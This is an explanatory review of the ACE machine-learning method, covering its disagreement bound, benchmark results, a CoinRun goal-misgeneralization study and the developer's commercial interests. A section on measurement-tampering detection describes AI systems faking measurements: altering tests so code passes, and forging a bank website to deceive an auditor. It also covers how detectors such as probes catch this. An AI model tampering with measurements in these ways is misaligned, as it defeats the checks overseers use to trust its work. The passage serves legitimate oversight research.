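The proof also treats the target data as one large set, while training uses batches. For images, each batch contains 64 target inputs, so ACE selects six when the bound is 0.1. If exactly 10% of the target data conflict, about 37% of batches contain fewer than six conflicts, and ACE must assign at least one wrong label in each of those batches. If 20% conflict, this happens in fewer than 1% of batches. It is therefore safer to set the bound somewhat below the expected share of conflicts.

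Even with a proper loss, heads can disagree based on unrelated features, like the head that reverses the background rule at dusk. Daniels and colleagues also name ACE's sensitivity to the chosen bound as a limitation.

### One bound or two

The conflicts in the more realistic datasets are far from evenly divided. When about half of the target inputs conflict, the shares are:

| Dataset | More common conflict | Less common conflict |
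|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | Landbird on water: 40% | Waterbird on land: 10% |
| CelebA-CC | Non-blond woman: 49% | Blond man: 1% |
| MultiNLI-CC-Binary | Contradiction without a negation word: 47% | Negation word without a contradiction: 3% |

Splitting a bound of 0.5 evenly would require 25% of each kind of conflict, more than any of the three datasets contains of the less common kind. Even a bound of 0.1 would require 5% of each, which is still too high for CelebA-CC and MultiNLI-CC-Binary. For these datasets, Daniels and colleagues use a combined loss with one bound for both kinds together. They keep separate bounds for the three synthetic datasets, where the groups are balanced.

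The choice between separate bounds and the combined loss significantly affected performance in the paper's tests. Separate bounds worked better on the balanced datasets, and the combined loss worked better on the unbalanced ones. A user doesn't know the target groups in advance, but unbalanced source labels, like those of Waterbirds-CC, may give a hint.

The combined loss removes a useful safeguard, because its single bound does not penalize heads that always disagree in the same direction. The blended "either" and "both" heads described earlier are such a pair. On every conflicting picture, the "either" head predicts "cow" and the "both" head predicts "camel". Two separate bounds would penalize this pair because they require both kinds of disagreement. The single bound also lets ACE meet its quota on CelebA-CC with non-blond women alone, which leaves the blond men out of the disagreement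 loss.

### Six datasets and five mixtures

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE with DivDis, D-BAT and ERM on the toy square, digits paired with clothing, digits paired with vehicles, Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and MultiNLI-CC-Binary. They set the mix rate of the target data to 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and ran three random seeds for each combination. ACE used a bound of either 0.1 or 0.5. They mainly measured the gain over ERM in accuracy on both features, using an oracle to match heads to features.

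Averaged over the datasets, ACE did better than the earlier methods when its bound held and was fairly close to the true mix rate. DivDis and D-BAT lost accuracy as the mixture moved away from the one that suits their losses. Benoit and colleagues had already found this sensitivity independently.

The results for individual datasets match the theory less closely, since ACE seems able to do well without meeting the condition in the proof. On Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and MultiNLI-CC-Binary, ACE with a bound of 0.5 roughly matched or beat every other method on worst-group accuracy across the range of mix rates. That range includes 0.1 and 0.25, where a bound of 0.5 is much too high and the loss is no longer proper.

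The gradual schedule seems to partly explain this. When Daniels and colleagues removed it, ACE with a bound of 0.5 did much worse at low mix rates, while ACE with a bound of 0.1 did only slightly worse. Raising the bound gradually gives the heads some time to separate on real conflicts before the bound becomes too large. Choosing the best epoch by validation loss may also help, because heads from an early epoch have had less training on wrong labels.

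In standard Waterbirds, where the background is the spurious feature, ACE with a bound of 0.5 classified backgrounds about 18 points more accurately than DivDis did. DivDis's weaker accuracy on the spurious feature lowers its score on a measure that counts both features, but it doesn't necessarily harm a user who wants only the intended one.

The comparison may be somewhat unfavorable to D-BAT. Daniels and colleagues tuned the weight on each disagreement loss once, mostly at mix rates near 0.5, and reused it for the other mixtures. They report that the best settings varied little in initial tests, but they expect D-BAT's best weight to depend on the mix rate. D-BAT's models also trained for half as many epochs as the ACE heads, as in the Waterbirds rerun.

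### Finding the bound without labels

ACE's loss on target data is ordinary cross-entropy on assigned labels, so it makes sense to add it to the source loss at full weight when comparing trained models. This total, measured on held-out source and target inputs, was almost perfectly correlated with ACE's test accuracy. Source loss alone was misleading, since ACE models with lower source loss tended to have higher test error.

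The same total can help find the bound. Take 100 target pictures with a mix rate of 0.2 and a correct pair of heads that are always 90% confident. ACE averages its loss over the selected pictures, which gives:

| Lower bound | Selected pictures with a real conflict | Selected pictures without one | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 10 | 0.94 |
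| 0.4 | 20 | 20 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 30 | 1.53 |

The loss stays flat until the bound passes the true mix rate and then rises sharply. In practice, heads retrained with a bound of 0.3 would learn to disagree on ten more pictures, so the rise would be less abrupt. Daniels and colleagues propose training with many bounds and keeping the highest one that doesn't raise the validation loss much.

They tested this on the four image datasets, varying both the total bound and the bound for the smaller kind of conflict. Validation loss predicted the mix rate very well on the two datasets with digits and moderately well on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC. This gap is expected, because natural images contain more irrelevant differences that can easily fill a quota that is too high.

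"Much worse" needs a threshold, and Daniels and colleagues admit that they chose theirs ad hoc. They kept bounds whose validation loss fell within the 20th percentile of an estimated distribution, and they picked that figure by looking at the true mix rates and the test results. Elsewhere they describe the threshold as 20% of the range of validation losses, which is generally a different number. They haven't tested whether the threshold works on other datasets or networks. The search also requires many training runs, each with its own bound.

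No experiment used a mix rate below 10%, so it is unknown how ACE behaves at 5%, a plausible rate for pictures collected without special effort. Batch size also limits how small the bound can be. With 64 target inputs per batch, any bound below 1.6% rounds down to zero selected inputs, and ACE becomes ordinary training.

### Detecting faked measurements

Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to a problem in AI oversight. Developers often reward a system according to measurements of an outcome because they can't observe the outcome directly. A coding system rewarded when a program passes tests, for example, could alter the tests instead of fixing the program. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four text datasets for studying how to detect such tampering.

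Each dataset has a trusted part, in which the measurements are always correct, and an untrusted part, in which some are wrong. The trusted part represents simple behavior that people understand well enough to rule out tampering. An example whose measurements are all positive is a real positive if the outcome is good and a fake positive if it is bad. The detector has to tell these apart without true labels from the untrusted part.

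One dataset contains short Python programs about a diamond in a vault. Some lines protect the vault and others rob it. Three measurements then check whether the vault holds a shiny enough object, whether it holds a hard enough object, and whether a printed description includes the word "Diamond". One fake positive passes all three measurements by replacing the diamond with an equally hard rock and overwriting the code that reports shine and the description. Of the 20,000 untrusted training programs, 40% are real positives, 10% are fake positives, 35% fail every measurement and 15% give inconsistent measurements.

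The other dataset Daniels and colleagues used contains stories written by GPT-4 about an AI that must reach a profit target. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find by checking the bank's website, phoning the bank and analyzing transactions. In some stories the AI plans to deceive the auditor, perhaps with a forged bank website. Of the 3,825 training examples, 13% are fake positives and 16% are real positives.

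This is complete correlation in a new setting. The trusted examples are the source data, and the untrusted ones are the target data. The true outcome is the intended feature, and "all measurements are positive" is the spurious one. In these datasets, the two features conflict in only one direction, because faking a good result serves no purpose when the result is already good. Daniels and colleagues therefore used only one of ACE's two kinds of disagreement, in which the measurement head outputs "good" and the outcome head outputs "bad". This also identifies the outcome head as the one to keep, without labeling any target inputs.

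They ran ACE (with a bound of 0.1) and DivDis on eight random seeds. They used two small language models, CodeGen-350M for the programs and Pythia-1B for the stories. The score was AUC, this time for ranking real positives above fake ones, where guessing gives 0.5. The two baselines were a classifier trained only on trusted examples and the model's own prediction that all measurements would be positive.

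The best earlier method, probing for evidence of tamper, relies on some tampering attempts failing. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, an online post that accompanies the datasets, gives the example of a diamond watched by two cameras. If an AI hacks only one, the recordings contradict each other. Roger and colleagues train a probe, a simple classifier on a network's internal representation, to distinguish untrusted examples with inconsistent measurements from trusted ones. The probe can then sometimes recognize successful tampering too.

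In the rerun by Daniels and colleagues, probing scored highest, with 0.985 on the diamond programs and 0.961 on the stories. ACE scored within 0.01 of probing on the programs and well above both baselines on the stories. DivDis also beat the baselines but scored lower than ACE, especially on the stories. In the original study, probing scored lower, at 0.95 and 0.86. Daniels and colleagues attribute the increase to small differences in the starting models and warn against comparing figures across the two studies.

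ACE's result is impressive because ACE doesn't use the measurements on untrusted examples, which probing needs. Daniels and colleagues argue that ACE could therefore help against a system capable enough never to leave traces of failed tampering. The argument is reasonable, but their experiment doesn't test it. According to Roger and colleagues, only two of the datasets lack strong evidence of failed tampering, one about text properties and one about the correctness of functions, and Daniels and colleagues used neither.

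ACE may also not be fully independent of the untrusted measurements. In the benchmark's usual procedure, the language model first learns to predict the measurements on both trusted and untrusted examples, and the detector builds on that model. If ACE's heads start from the same model, they use a representation that the untrusted measurements have already shaped.

The bound of 0.1 was well chosen because about 10% of the untrusted examples were fake. Someone monitoring a real system wouldn't know that rate, which could be zero if the system behaved well. With the same bound, ACE would then still assign opposite labels to a tenth of the examples, and the outcome head would learn to flag good outcomes. Preventing this would depend on the loss-based search for a bound, which Daniels and colleagues tried only on images.

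Untrusted examples also differ from trusted ones in difficulty. For the diamond programs, Roger and colleagues used 29 easy code templates for the trusted set and added 76 hard ones for the untrusted set. A head could satisfy ACE's loss by outputting "bad" for any unfamiliar code. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest the domain adaptation penalty discussed earlier. Real positives in the untrusted set also contain unfamiliar code, so ACE's high score on these programs shows that it mostly avoided this shortcut.

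In a comment on *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a reader who planned to use the datasets in a forthcoming paper doubted that the benchmark matters much in practice. The reader argued that people can't build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks they want AI systems to do, but still considered the problem a useful testbed for oversight methods. Roger and colleagues call the diamond dataset their least realistic one.

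### The coin that moved

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) had earlier applied ACE to the video-game agent that learned to run past a coin. In *CoinRun*, they first trained an agent with the usual reward on 100,000 levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end.

The ACE agent then explored 50 new levels in which the coin was placed at random. It moved mainly to the right and saved images from the first 50 time steps of each level. It received no reward in these levels and no sign that it had found the coin. ACE used these images and the earlier rewarded ones to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end of the level and one for getting the coin.

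A person can choose between them by looking at two pictures, each showing a situation that one candidate rates highly. This is the same kind of choice as picking a DivDis head with a single label. The agent then trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward. A "prudent" version skipped the human choice and maximized the average of the two candidates. Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 further levels:

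| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random mix of moving and jumping right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent with one human choice | 71.70% |

The rightward baseline matters because an agent can pick up a coin by accident on its way. The standard agent beat the baseline by only 3.63 percentage points, which might reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The ACE agent beat it by 16.20 points, and the claim that ACE improved on the standard agent more than fourfold comes from the ratio of these two margins. The ACE agent got the coin 12.57 percentage points more often than the standard agent but still missed it in 28% of levels.

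The ACE agent's behavior is better evidence than the ratio. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall even though the coin was behind it, while the ACE agent turned back and collected the coin. In another, the standard agent stayed away from a coin that had monsters behind it, while the ACE agent went straight to the coin. These are selected examples, but they show a change of goal that a small gain in general skill wouldn't produce.

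The comparison lacks some useful controls. The ACE agent had extra practice on levels with moved coins, and the standard agent had none. That practice was tiny compared with the original 200 million time steps, but giving the standard agent the same practice with the wrong candidate reward would have isolated the effect of the goal. Training an agent on the true reward in the new levels would have shown how many coins an agent can realistically collect. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* had counted how often an agent would run into an invisible coin, a baseline that separates accidental pickups from deliberate ones better than random rightward movement does. With 50,000 test levels, sampling error is only about 0.2 points, but the study doesn't report variation between training runs.

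Unlabeled levels can reveal that two goals lead to different behavior, but a person made the choice that produced the 71.70% result. Kahn (2023), writing in *Fortune*, described a more autonomous process in which ACE forms hypotheses and repeatedly tests them against new data until one fits. Kahn also reported that Stuart Armstrong had seen good progress with half as many new levels.

Armstrong and colleagues call ACE a proprietary algorithm and don't give its loss, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment from the paper alone. The 2023 agent may also have used a different version from the one Daniels and colleagues described two years later.

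### Commercial interests

Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who worked on both studies, founded Aligned AI, the British company behind the method. Kahn listed Gorman as its chief executive and Armstrong as its chief technology officer. The company partly funded the 2025 study, as did the US National Institute on Aging. Because all the ACE results described here come from teams that include the company's founders, replication by a group without a financial interest would make them considerably more convincing.

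Aligned AI has applied for a US patent on a loss that rewards disagreement on "a subset of the unlabeled training data instances". According to Prosecution Insights' *Systems and Methods for Improved Training of Machine Learning Models*, by May 2026 the examiner had rejected most of the 20 claims as obvious given two earlier patent applications. The rejection was not final, and all the claims were still pending.
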